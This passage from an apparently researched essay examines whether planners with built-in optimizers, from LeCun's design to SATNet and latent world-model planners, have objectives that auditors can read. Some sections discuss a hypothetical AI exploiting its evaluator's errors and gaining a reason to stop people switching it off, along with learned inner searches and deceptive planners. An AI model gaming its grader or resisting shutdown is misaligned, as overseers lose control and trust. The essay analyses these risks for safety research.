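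A commenter objected that LeCun's cost module receives states from the perception module and the world model, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease the scorer's problem but would make the labelling harder. If someone feels physically well but is in mental distress, the right label depends on which of the two the state vector represents, and the labellers may be unable to tell. He was also puzzled about how an immutable cost could work with a world model that keeps learning. If the 212th number in the vector represents "people in the path" this year and something else next year, the same formula now implements a different rule. LeCun made the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent this kind of drift.

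The most detailed reply came from another commenter, who proposed changes to H-JEPA, the hierarchical form of JEPA in LeCun's design. An added "altruism controller" would record how much of each plan's appeal comes from concern for people and how much from things like energy and resources. Saving energy might rightly matter most when the robot plans a single movement, but people's happiness should matter most in its plan for the day. If a day's plan were driven mostly by resources, that would be a warning sign, and the system would reconsider the plan at a higher level. Other modules would check plans against human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines. Separate networks would translate the world model's states into text, and the upper levels of the world model would learn slowly enough for people to keep up, perhaps changing little in five years.

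The proposal's author conceded that the controller might fail or that the robot might tamper with it. Byrnes answered that he would have no idea what code to write for the modules that check plans, even if only one person's opinions mattered. The controller is easier to imagine, because the cost function already lists its terms separately and someone could label "joy" as concern for people and "battery" as self-interest. But those labels would be based on the terms' names, which may not match what the terms measure. If the joy term really responds to smiles, the controller would count a plan to make people smile as altruism.

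Another reply is that engineers don't need the right cost function at the start. They can build weak systems, see what goes wrong and correct it, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. One participant in the discussion of LeCun's path attributed this view to LeCun. Byrnes answers that engineers can't patch some faults even when they can reproduce them, because machine learning has no general method for making a network robust against inputs chosen to fool it. He adds that if capabilities research comes first, people may know how to build a powerful selfish agent years before they know how to build a kind one.

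He does not think the task is hopeless. Humans are sometimes kind, so some set of innate drives can produce kindness, and he guesses the human set would fit in hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode. But nobody knows what those lines are, and they might work only for someone who grows up with a human body among other humans.

### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

An ordinary classifier's inputs fall in its blind spots by accident. A planner compares many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, so it tends to pick plans that the evaluator overrates.

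If an evaluator is accurate except for one plan in a million, which it rates far too high, a search through ten plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a plan, while a search through ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. Small errors have a similar effect. If all plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner among 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the winner among 1,000 by about 3.2. A better solver makes this worse because its choices follow the evaluator's ratings more closely, including the mistaken ones.

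Byrnes applies this to both learned parts of his imagined system. Films of happy people might trigger the frozen scorer just as real happy people do. A system that started editing such films might find that certain textures raise the score far above that of any real scene, which would give it a reason to stop people from switching the film off. The critic is vulnerable in a similar way. A system that can invent new technology can take actions unlike any in history, and its search for low predicted costs will find whichever of them the critic misjudges most favourably, so the system will rate as very good a plan that people would call an exploit.

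*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner, 2022) objects to the design itself, in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose people want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, and they succeed in making the actor pursue high grades. Turner argues that this actor pursues grades rather than diamonds. He compares it to a child who cares above all that his mother judges him to be working hard, and who therefore gains from fooling her, whereas a child who cares about working hard gains nothing from doing so.

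A planner can exploit its grader's errors even when it has no incentive to tamper with the grader. If it uses its present grader to evaluate futures in which that grader has been replaced, the replacement itself doesn't raise a plan's score, but the planner still prefers any plan that the present grader overrates. A better grader helps only up to a point, because the search then favours plans that fool the better grader. The number of plans also grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With 10 possible actions at each of 12 steps, there are a trillion plans, and the grader must not badly overrate any that the search might reach. LeCun's actor and cost module closely match this planner and grader.

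A critic of Turner's post answered that planning is too useful to give up, so researchers will have to learn to use it safely. Turner replied that he doesn't object to planning itself. He objects to having an agent optimize the output of a grader that values diamonds when the agent could value diamonds itself. An agent that values diamonds itself might consider a few plans and judge them by its own values, without searching for the highest possible grade. It can still make terrible mistakes. The child who values hard work, for example, might ask a friend to operate on his brain to cure his daydreaming. He would be wrong about the result, but he would not have been looking for an error to exploit.

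Under Turner's remedy, the agent's values take shape in training, so auditors have no separate cost function to inspect and lose the advantage that built-in optimizers were supposed to offer. The remedy may not remove the conflict either. If the child's idea of hard work differs a little from his mother's, he will sincerely choose plans that she would consider cheating.

Game programs are some evidence that the danger is manageable. MuZero trains on games it played using its own search. If its value function overrates a position, the search steers towards that position, the game goes badly, and training corrects the value. Warehouse robots could learn in much the same way, but the correction would come too late if an overrated plan did irreversible damage.

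Designers could also penalize plans that look unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to cripple the system's ability to learn new things and do research. Or designers could keep the evaluator out of the search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model when it trains on the helper's output than when the helper only inspects it, as an interpretability tool does. If so, a decoder that checks finished plans for harm should be more trustworthy than the same decoder used as a term in the cost function. This advantage shrinks if engineers rerun the planner until a plan passes, because the check then becomes part of the search.

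Byrnes restated his worry in July 2026 in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (AGI is AI with human-level general abilities). He exempts today's language models because he thinks they get most of their ability from imitating people. LeCun calls them intrinsically unsafe for that same reason.

### Modules that learn to optimize

In the arguments so far, each module does the job its designers gave it, even if badly. A further argument is that some modules would learn to run a search of their own. The built-in search may reduce the benefit of learning another, but a hand-coded search over actions does little to help a network with perception or evaluation, so modules for those tasks could still benefit from learning one.

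The critic is the clearest case because, to predict whether a robot's battery will run out, it has to anticipate what the actor will do, and looking ahead is a good way to anticipate a planner. A commenter on Byrnes's critique argued that the actor and the critic will probably each develop a specialized world model and some ability to plan, because the critic has to estimate the cost of what the actor will do and the actor has to look for what the critic rates well. Even without any scheming, the actor might end up maximizing something other than the critic's estimate, in which case the labels on the modules would mislead an auditor.

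*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* raises the worry that training the whole system together could lead the world model or the configurator to learn policies of its own. The configurator has to coordinate all the other modules, so some joint training seems likely.

The best reply is to train the world model only on its prediction errors. Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, assumes that such a model may well contain a search and argues that this need not matter. The model might, for example, try several interpretations of a scene and keep the one that fits best. If it judges the fit by a poor criterion, it predicts poorly until training corrects it, which is a failure of ability rather than safety. The danger begins when the model performs a calculation because of its effects on the world outside the program. Training doesn't reward this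 if the answer already exists when the model makes its guess, as with the next word in a text written years ago. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, also traces only the program's intended operations. If the model happened to improve its score by corrupting the computer's memory, the gradient would not reinforce this.

Byrnes calls the claim that training will keep a predictor within these bounds a low-confidence hunch, and he finds it easier to believe of a model made of explicit variables and probabilities than of a deep network. A commenter objected that a deceptive planner might arise because it is a simple solution, even if nothing rewards deception. Byrnes answered that a predictor that cannot plan in the real world should be simpler still. The commenter doubted that planning is a separate ability, since a model that can predict the world and search over strategies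 may already have most of what it needs to plan. Neither had evidence to settle the question. Byrnes also warned that a safe world model would be only a tiny step towards a safe agent, because it would not settle what the agent values.

Auditors can distort a model by acting on what they read in it. Byrnes imagines people who secretly read a model's forecasts of share prices while it is still learning. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its forecasts of rises therefore come true more often than its forecasts of falls, and it gradually stops forecasting falls. Something similar could happen to a robot's world model if people quietly step in whenever it predicts an accident. The remedy is to include the interventions in the model's data or to stop its learning before the audit begins.

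### Where the two cases part

Both sides accept that a built-in optimizer's cost has a known place, and both accept that its learned inputs may be hard to understand. Four factual questions divide them:

1. Can researchers work out what a learned cost favours, and tell a measure of joy from a measure of smiles?
2. Do a planner's actions achieve the low costs it predicts, or does a stronger search find more of the evaluator's errors?
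3. Do networks trained around a built-in search still learn searches of their own?
4. How well can researchers read a search that a network learned by itself? The claim that states are easier to decode than aims depends on this comparison.

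## Can the learned objective be recovered and read?

Gould and colleagues allow a trivial rewriting in which any f(x) is the y that minimizes ‖y − f(x)‖², so knowing that a network minimizes something does not narrow down what it does. An objective is informative only if its form ruled out some behaviours from the start.

Quadratic programs might seem to have such a form, but Amos and Kolter prove that an OptNet layer can reproduce the most common type of network layer. That type multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and replaces negative numbers with zero. The same output solves

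$$\min_{z \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \| z - (Wx + b) \|^2.$$

If Wx + b is (3, −2), for example, the closest point without negative entries is (3, 0), which is also what the ordinary layer returns. An engineer could convert a whole network of such layers into a stack of quadratic programs without changing any output, and the stack would be no easier to explain than the original. The reverse conversion can require many more parameters. Amos and Kolter show that for some functions an OptNet layer computes with p parameters, an ordinary two-layer network needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with p, so the OptNet form widens the range of behaviours possible at a given size.

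Equilibrium layers have a trivial version too. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, write it as

$$G(y, x) = (1 - \eta)\, y + \eta f(x).$$

With η between 0 and 1, each repetition moves y part of the way towards f(x), so y converges to f(x) for any f. But this has no benefit, because computing G already requires computing f. Liu and colleagues ask what an equilibrium layer can compute if G has to be simple. They require that G bring any two values of y closer together, and that its slope in x be bounded for any given y. On a bounded set of inputs, the fixed points of such layers are exactly the *locally Lipschitz* functions, whose slope is bounded near each input but may be much steeper near some inputs than others.

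The function 1/x, for positive x up to 1, is an example. Repeating

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta (xy - 1)$$

gives 1/x without any division. For x = 0.5 and η = 0.5, starting from 0, the values are 0.5, 0.875, 1.16 and so on, approaching 2. The theorem does exclude something, since a function that jumps from one value to another is not locally Lipschitz. But that is a restriction on smoothness. A layer that steers a robot towards its charger and one that steers it into a wall can both meet it.

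### Restrictions that do narrow an objective

An auditor knows something about a learned objective before inspecting it if the designers let training change only part of it. They may have fixed some of its terms, given it few parameters, or defined it over quantities with a physical meaning.

The denoising layers described earlier have a fixed term, which keeps the output close to the measured signal, and a penalty that training can change. A fixed term helps only if the learned terms can't outweigh it. Amos and Kolter call the penalty learned from a random start very interpretable, but it was too strong to work well. Someone who looked only at its pattern would have recognized the right idea without noticing the excessive strength. Keeping the learned pattern of zeros and adjusting the remaining entries reduced the error to slightly above that of total variation denoising.

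Limiting the number of parameters can make an objective much easier to read. SATNet is a layer that learns the rules of logical puzzles from solved examples. For 9×9 Sudoku, it has 729 yes-or-no variables, one for each number in each cell. Its objective is a matrix of 531,441 entries, one for every pair of variables. In *Learning Symmetric Rules with SATNet*, Lim, Oh and Yang (2022) used the fact that a solved Sudoku stays solved when two numbers are swapped throughout the grid, or two rows are swapped within the same band of three. They required the objective to stay the same under all such swaps, which left 18 parameters.

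There are 18 parameters because each is the weight of one kind of pair of entries, and there are 3 × 3 × 2 kinds. The two entries can be in the same row, in different rows of one band, or in different bands. Columns have the same three possibilities, and the two entries contain either the same number or different ones. A person can read all 18 parameters. One of them, for instance, is the weight for equal numbers in the same row but in different blocks.

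This depends on knowing the puzzle's symmetries. If a variant of Sudoku had a special rule for the top left cell, the 18 weights couldn't express it, and the layer would learn a simple but wrong objective. Lim and colleagues also found that the symmetries appear early in training without anyone imposing them, as clusters of similar entries in SATNet's matrix. They wrote an algorithm that detects these clusters and restricts the objective to match them. So at least for puzzles, training can produce a structure that people recognize.

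Physical variables help in a different way, because an auditor can interpret each number separately. The learned pendulum planner described earlier has a target and a weight for every component of its state and action. But the meaning of its objective also depends on the world model that predicts the states.

### The same behaviour under different costs

Training usually scores a system's behaviour, so it can produce any objective that leads to good behaviour, and an auditor reads whichever one it produced. Some differences between these objectives are harmless. For example, doubling all of an objective's values doesn't change any decision.

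Some parts of a learned objective can mislead an auditor. When a constraint is active, part of the cost may have no effect on training. Terms can also cancel. Suppose a robot's cost falls by 3 whenever it enters the kitchen and rises by 3 whenever it leaves. If every trip starts and ends outside the kitchen and the planner looks ahead to the end of the trip, the two terms cancel on every route. An auditor who found only the first term might think someone had trained the robot to seek out the kitchen.

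A cost can also compensate for an error in the world model. Suppose a push of size a moves a trolley from x to x + 2a, and the trolley should stop at 10. A planner with a correct model minimizes (x + 2a − 10)² and chooses a = (10 − x)/2. A planner whose model wrongly predicts that the push moves the trolley only to x + a chooses the same a if its target is (10 + x)/2.

| Start | Target in the learned cost | Push | Position the model predicts | Actual position |
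|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The second planner's cost is a quarter of the first's for every possible push, so the two would choose the same push even if a weak motor ruled out the best one. Watching the trolley would never distinguish them. An auditor who looked up the second planner's target at the start would find 5, and might conclude that the planner will stop the trolley halfway.

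Testing the world model on real transitions exposes the error. For a push of 5 from position 0, the model predicts 5, but the trolley arrives at 10. More pushes show that the trolley always moves twice as far as predicted. The auditor can then translate the cost into real positions. If the trolley starts at x and the model predicts p, the trolley ends up at 2p − x. A predicted position of (10 + x)/2 is therefore a real position of 10 for every x, so the target that seemed to move with x is actually fixed.

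Correcting the model without translating the cost would make the behaviour worse. With the true model and the old target, the trolley would go from 0 to 5, then to 7.5, then to 8.75, approaching 10 gradually instead of reaching it in one push. The example is unusually easy because the model makes the same error everywhere. A robot's model may be accurate on dry floors and wrong on wet ones, and an auditor who tests only dry floors would misread the part of the cost that compensates for the model's errors on wet floors.

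### Why a wrong model can still give the right actions

Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such compensation is possible for a very wide class of planners. Let Q(s, a) be the true long-run cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and let V(s) be the true long-run cost of state s under optimal actions. The planner's model predicts a next state ŝ₊, which may be wrong. Gros and Zanon replace the cost of a single step with

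$$\hat L(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[ V(\hat s_+) \right],$$

where γ is the discount on later costs and E the average over the model's predictions. A planner that looks one step ahead adds to this the discounted value of the state it expects, γE[V(ŝ₊)]. The two terms containing the prediction cancel, leaving Q(s, a), and the action with the lowest Q is the optimal one by definition. The theorem extends this to any number of steps, if the planner uses V as its terminal cost and V stays finite along the predicted states.

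If the model is exact, this modified cost equals the true one. Otherwise it also includes corrections for the model's errors. The theorem means engineers can keep a simple model and use reinforcement learning to adjust the cost until the system performs well. They don't need to compute the formula, because training finds the adjustment from data. But the adjusted cost may no longer resemble the task they originally specified.

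Gros and Zanon keep limits on actions fixed, but they point out that safety limits on states generally have to change along with the cost. Suppose the trolley must never pass 12. If engineers write this as a limit on the predicted position, the planner with the wrong model may push as hard as 12 from position 0, and the trolley would end up at 24. The correct limit on the prediction is (12 + x)/2, which is 6 at the start. A hand-written limit is easy to read but fails if the model is wrong. Training might adjust the limit so that it holds, but it would then be hard to recognize as "stay below 12".

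### What a known planner adds

Inferring a human's preferences is a harder version of this problem, because we can't look up how the human plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases, limitations and false beliefs. They show that any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose.

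More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. So whatever an assistant does based on a guessed reward, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

The usual remedy in statistics is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They argue that this fails too, because some of the simplest pairs of planner and reward are useless. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward that is always zero. Another combines a planner that takes whichever action gives the most immediate reward with a reward of 1 for the action the person takes and 0 for all others. This second pair is the trivial argmin again, expressed as a reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward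 of a sensible explanation also gives one of similar length, in which the person has the opposite wants and always fails to satisfy them. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is short.

A built-in optimizer removes one unknown, the planner. An auditor can see in the code that the solver looks for low costs, which rules out a machine that seeks high ones. The world model, which corresponds to a person's beliefs, may still be learned and wrong, but the auditor can test it on recorded transitions. Knowing the planner is not enough to infer the cost from behaviour alone, because a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the machine does would fit the same behaviour. An auditor with access to the cost function doesn't have to infer it but still has to understand it, and how hard that is depends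 on the system.

### Extracting the rules of Sudoku

SATNet provides the clearest test because the rules it should learn are known. A 4×4 Sudoku has 64 true-or-false statements, such as "cell 1 contains a 3". The rules can be written as clauses, such as "cell 1 is not a 3, or cell 2 is not a 3". A MaxSAT solver looks for the assignment of true and false that satisfies as many clauses as possible. SATNet stores the clauses in a matrix S, with a row for each clause and a column for each statement. An entry is 1 if the statement appears in the clause, −1 if its negation does, and 0 if neither does.

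Training needs gradients, so SATNet replaces true and false with vectors of length 1, and the entries of S can take any value. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, trained it on 4×4 puzzles until it solved 99.89% of the test puzzles. They then tried to read S in the obvious way, by rounding every entry to 1, −1 or 0. They tested every possible rounding threshold and gave the resulting clauses to an exact solver, which solved none of the test puzzles at any threshold.

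They also tried the reverse, putting the true rules of Sudoku into S, and SATNet solved only 53.95% of the test puzzles. So the matrix does not contain clauses in the sense its design suggests, even though SATNet gives nearly perfect answers after training.

The explanation is that SATNet's solver never uses S directly. It minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, v_i^\top v_j, \qquad C = S^\top S,$$

where v_i is the vector for statement i. Many different matrices S give the same C. Reversing all the signs in a row, for instance, changes nothing. Some lists of clauses even lose all their content on the way to C. Li and colleagues give the example of the rule that a third bit is 1 exactly when one of two other bits is 1 but not both. It takes four clauses, whose contributions cancel so completely that C is 4 times the identity matrix. The objective then has the same value for every possible answer.

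Li and colleagues therefore read C instead. A positive c_ij penalizes two statements for having the same truth value, and a negative one penalizes them for differing, so the whole objective can be read as a list of weighted preferences about pairs. They prove that such a list can express any rule of propositional logic if extra variables are allowed. The rule "cells 1 and 2 are not both 3" takes three preferences, each with weight w. The statements "cell 1 is 3" and "cell 2 is 3" should differ in truth value, and each should be false. An assignment that makes both true violates all three preferences, and every other assignment violates exactly one, so only the forbidden case gets a higher penalty.

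An exact solver using these decoded preferences solved every 4×4 test puzzle, including those that SATNet got wrong, so the errors came from SATNet's approximate solver rather than from the objective. Li and colleagues also verified that the decoded rules and the human-written rules agree on all of the roughly 85,000 puzzles that have a unique solution and no superfluous clues. No other work described here comes closer to a full reading of a learned objective. Being able to read the objective also made it easy to correct. In a version of SATNet that learns C directly, they translated the rule that a cell can't contain two numbers into weights and added them to C. That version then solved all the test puzzles.

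The method reached its limit on ordinary 9×9 puzzles, of which SATNet solved 88.3%. The decoded objective had hundreds of thousands of clauses, and after several hours the solvers had neither verified it nor found a counterexample. Li and colleagues also checked the puzzles that SATNet got wrong, and in every case the objective rated the true solution above SATNet's answer. This suggests that the 9×9 objective was also correct, but it could still be wrong on puzzles they did not check. The verification also compared the learned rules with rules that people had already written. An auditor who doesn't know what a system has learned would have no such rules to compare, and would have to interpret the decoded clauses directly.

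OptNet's Sudoku experiment raises the same difficulty in a simpler setting. Amos and Kolter used a generic quadratic program with a small fixed Q, the given numbers as the linear term q, and the conditions z ≥ 0 and Az = b, so training had to put the rules into A. With 9,000 training puzzles, the layer learned most of the rules in three passes through the data and did well on new puzzles. A ten-layer convolutional network also fitted the training puzzles but did much worse on new ones. Amos and Kolter measured success by the share of puzzles solved, which doesn't show whether A looks like the rules.

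The learned equations in A need not look like the rules of Sudoku. One rule says that the four numbers for a cell add up to 1, and another that the four entries for "3" in a row add up to 1. Replacing the second equation with the sum of both leaves the solutions unchanged, but the new equation mixes a cell with a row and matches no rule of Sudoku. Training could produce any such mixture. An auditor who knows the rules can use linear algebra to check whether A implies them. One who doesn't would have to look for a simple set of equations equivalent to A, and there may be several.

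### Costs that a network rewrites

An objective can refer to familiar quantities such as speed and still be hard to interpret if a network keeps changing it. Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, 2023) trained a racing drone by reinforcement learning. Its objective is a quadratic cost function over physical states and controls, and a neural network uses the drone's observations to set the coefficients. A planner with given equations of motion then finds the controls that minimize this function. The drone flew at up to 21 metres per second, matching the best systems without a planner, and coped better with unfamiliar situations than a network alone.

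*CA-AC-MPC* (2026), which describes an accelerated version of the design, notes that the network outputs new cost coefficients at each time step. As with the MPC adapter described earlier, an auditor can read each set but not the rule for choosing it. If the term for speed v changes from v² − 40v to v² − 16v, its minimum moves from 20 to 8 metres per second, and the planner slows the drone down. The coefficients don't reveal whether the reason is a sharp turn, a gate or a strange reflection. None of the individual costs contains the purpose of the flight, which is to finish the course quickly.

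Romero and colleagues found that the coefficients of the learned costs are related to the Hessian of the critic, the network that estimates long-run value during training. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the estimated value curves in each direction. This relationship makes sense if the learned costs penalize a deviation more heavily where it would do more damage to the rest of the flight. A large coefficient on speed would then mean that speed matters a great deal at this point on the course, rather than that the drone has a lasting preference for a certain speed. To learn what the drone prefers in the long run, an auditor would have to study the critic, which is an ordinary neural network.

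Researchers were trying to interpret such networks before planners of this kind became common. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. They found that learned rewards often depend on incidental features of the environment. They also found that the methods often picked up changes in the reward that don't matter, of the kind shown in the kitchen example, and suggested that interpreting rewards may require different tools from interpreting policies.

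### Maps of latent cost

Researchers have recently found a more direct way to inspect the objective of planners that compare a predicted state with a picture of the goal. They place the agent at every possible position in a simulator, compute the planner's cost at each one, and compare these costs with the lengths of the shortest paths to the goal. This doesn't require decoding the vectors.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) did this for LeWorldModel in Two-Room, where a dot has to move from one room to another through a doorway. For one goal, the rank correlation between cost and path length was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map. A rank correlation of 1 means both put all positions in the same order, and −1 means the orders are opposite. The maps also showed regions far from the goal where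 the cost was much lower than in their surroundings, and in every failed attempt the agent got stuck in one place. The planner reached 91% of goals that were 25 steps away, but only 27% of those 75 steps away.

The formula for this cost fits on one line. The maps show that its natural reading, "get closer to the goal", is correct only near the goal. The cost measures a similarity between vectors that usually accompanies what people want but sometimes doesn't, just as smiles don't always accompany joy. Here researchers could distinguish the similarity from what people want and see where the two diverge.

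The encoder had kept track of the dot. Work by You and colleagues found that methods that compare each vector only with its nearest neighbours could reconstruct the layout of the rooms. They suggest that the vectors lie on a curved surface, while the planner's cost function measures straight-line distance through the space around it. Two places can then be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like neighbouring turns of a spiral staircase. Measuring distance along the surface, with the same encoder and world model, raised success on the most distant goals to about 95%.

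Singh (2026) reached a similar diagnosis in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, using a reproduction of LeWorldModel. The average latent distance between two positions was 15.9 when they were less than 20 units apart, 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, and 19.9 beyond 150 units, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the cost. Yet a linear model could recover the dot's position from the same latent vectors to within 1.7 units on average. So even if an auditor shows that the vectors contain the position, the cost may not depend on it in a sensible way.

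Singh then replaced the cost and left everything else unchanged. The planner reached 26% of the distant goals with the original cost and 88% with the distance between decoded positions. A third cost, which a small network had learned from the number of steps between recorded frames, raised this to 98%, although it tracked straight-line distance less accurately. For pairs of positions the same distance apart, the learned cost was 24% higher when the wall separated them than when they were in the same room, while the original cost was 4% lower. This comparison was enough to show that the learned cost reflected travel time.

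The ranking was different for the weights that LeWorldModel's developers had released. With those weights, the decoded positions gave 70%, the learned cost 34% and the original 14%. That world model's predictions were less accurate, and the learned cost became unreliable on the imagined states. These maps are drawn from real pictures, so they can make the cost look better than it is on the states the planner imagines. Singh tested one environment, with one training run per model.

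The fault also occurs outside LeWorldModel. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, found it with I-JEPA, an encoder trained on general images, and saw something similar with DINOv2. They used a similar two-room environment with a movable wall and doorway. On 16 combinations of layout and goal, they took pairs of positions and checked whether the cost was lower for the one with the shorter path to the goal. The cost ranked 71.9% of pairs correctly overall, but only 48.5% of pairs on the far side of the wall, which is no better than chance. They then trained a small add-on for the encoder, mainly on the assumption that later moments in a successful attempt are closer to the goal. This raised the figures to 85.8% and 77.1%, although the add-on had never seen these layouts. In the original layout, the success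 rate rose from 54% to 98%.

Each of these maps covered 688 positions, or roughly 26 values for each of two coordinates. At the same resolution, a map of a gripper with three coordinates for position and three for orientation would need about 309 million points, even without an object to pick up. For larger systems, auditors would have to sample. Some evidence suggests that robots have the same problem. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) found that with a five-step rollout, world models ranked robot actions reliably only for targets five to ten control steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53. A predictor 81 times larger predicted better but did not extend this range.

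A cost can also pass a reasonable test of its meaning and still work less well for planning than a simpler one. In *Progress-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) trained a cost to estimate how many steps separate two moments in a demonstration. In Two-Room, its correlation with the true number of actions needed was 0.71, compared with 0.28 for latent distance, and planning with it reached every goal. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the learned cost also ordered moments more reliably, with a correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.79. But planning with it succeeded in only 69% of trials, compared with 86% for latent distance in the same model.

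Nearly all the failures came after the agent had touched the block. Bai and Xiong think latent distance preserves the fine geometry that matters at that stage, while the learned cost mainly tracks progress. An auditor could correctly describe the learned cost as a measure of progress, but no one could tell from that description that the block often ends up in the wrong place.

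## Does behaviour follow from the objective that is written down?

An auditor who reads an objective correctly can still predict the wrong behaviour, for three reasons. The solver may fail to find the plan that minimizes the objective. The world model may be wrong about some plan, so that the solver chooses it because it has the best predicted score, even though its true score is bad. Or the learned parts may change after the audit.

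### When the solver misses

In most equilibrium layers, nothing ensures that the solver reaches a fixed point or that only one exists. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a network path-independent if it ends up with the same behaviour from any starting point. The rule x ← (x + 1)/2 is path-independent because it approaches 1 from any starting point. Starting from 9, for example, it gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on. The rule x ← x + 1 is not path-independent, because its result depends on where it starts and how long it runs.

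To test a network, Anil and colleagues solved its equation twice for each input, once from the usual starting point and once from the solution to a different input. They scored how well the two results agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement. Of two networks trained on small mazes and tested on larger ones, one scored 0.32 and had an accuracy of 87%, while the other scored 1.00 and made no mistakes. When they searched for starting points that would mislead the solver, the first network's accuracy fell to zero and the second's stayed at 100%. So an auditor who knows the first network's weights and equation also needs to know the starting point to predict its output.

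Anil and colleagues made networks more path-independent by starting half of the training examples from random values, and the networks also did better on harder problems. A network can also give correct answers without converging. One of theirs kept cycling through a series of values, and two solvers led it into different cycles, but it was right on more than 99.9% of mazes with either solver. It is therefore more useful for an auditor to check whether the answer depends on the starting point than whether the solver has converged.

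An argmin layer can fail because its problem has no usable solution. Suppose an earlier network produces the constraints x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 2. No pair of numbers satisfies both. If the second constraint is x₁ + 1.0001x₂ = 2 instead, there is a solution, but it is x₁ = −9,999 and x₂ = 10,000. *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) showed that some inputs make such layers return undefined numbers, including in a simulated speed planner for a car. A fixed fallback action is not a good remedy for the planner, since the safest speed depends on the traffic.

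Their remedy replaces the constraints with similar ones that the solver can handle. It prevented every undefined output in their tests, but the layer then satisfies slightly different constraints from the ones it received. Wong and colleagues also list bugs that can make popular solvers return answers that break the constraints. An auditor can catch such answers with a separate check, because testing whether an answer satisfies a constraint is much easier than finding one that does.

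Planners can also fail because they try only a tiny fraction of the possible plans. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) cites a case where the cross-entropy method, with a limited budget, failed even though its model of the world was perfect. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many failures of three published latent planners are due to the search. The planners' world models predict one state for every block of five actions, but the standard search draws each of the five actions separately at random. The actions' effects largely cancel, so the search seldom tries a sustained push in one direction.

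Yin and colleagues drew one action per block and repeated it five times, keeping the world model, the cost and the number of candidate plans the same. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without changing the objective (at least 38%, allowing for chance). These include cases where the old search missed the minimum, and cases where it found a plan that the model overrated and the new search did not.

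On Wall, a task in which an agent has to pass through a door to reach its goal, the new search removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, so the cost function did not cause those 11.

### A layer derived from an objective

The designers of CRATE, a type of transformer, derived each of its layers as one step of an optimization. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, start from the objective

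$$\max_Z \; R(Z) - R^c(Z; U) - \lambda \| Z \|_0,$$

where Z contains a vector for each patch of an image. R measures how widely all the vectors spread, and R^c how widely they spread within a set of learned subspaces U. The last term counts the entries that are not zero. A good representation is therefore varied as a whole, compact within each subspace, and mostly zeros. In each layer, an attention step is supposed to lower R^c, and a second step makes the vectors sparser.

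Yu and colleagues call the result "fully mathematically interpretable" and checked it on a large collection of photographs. In most layers of the trained network, both R^c and the share of non-zero entries were lower than in the layer before, and training improved this. A 2026 textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, still presents the layers as lowering both measures.

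Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found an error in the attention step. R^c is a sum of logarithms, which one can approximate by

$$\log(1 + x) \approx x - \tfrac{1}{2} x^2.$$

The step the network carries out uses only the second term. Lowering log(1 + x) requires reducing x, but lowering −x²/2 requires increasing it. Starting from x = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the correct gradient leads to 0.43 and the second term alone leads to 0.55. In a test with 12 attention steps and random weights, R^c went up at every step, so the part of the layer meant to compress the vectors was spreading them out.

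The complete network behaves better than this suggests, apparently because the second step also compresses. Before training, the measure that the layers should reduce (the objective with its sign reversed) fell almost steadily through the first 9 of 12 layers and then rose. But training on small images made this measure worse at nearly every layer, which seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that training helped. The two results may be compatible, because Yu and colleagues plotted R^c and sparsity, while Hu and colleagues plotted a total that also includes R, and the two groups used different images.

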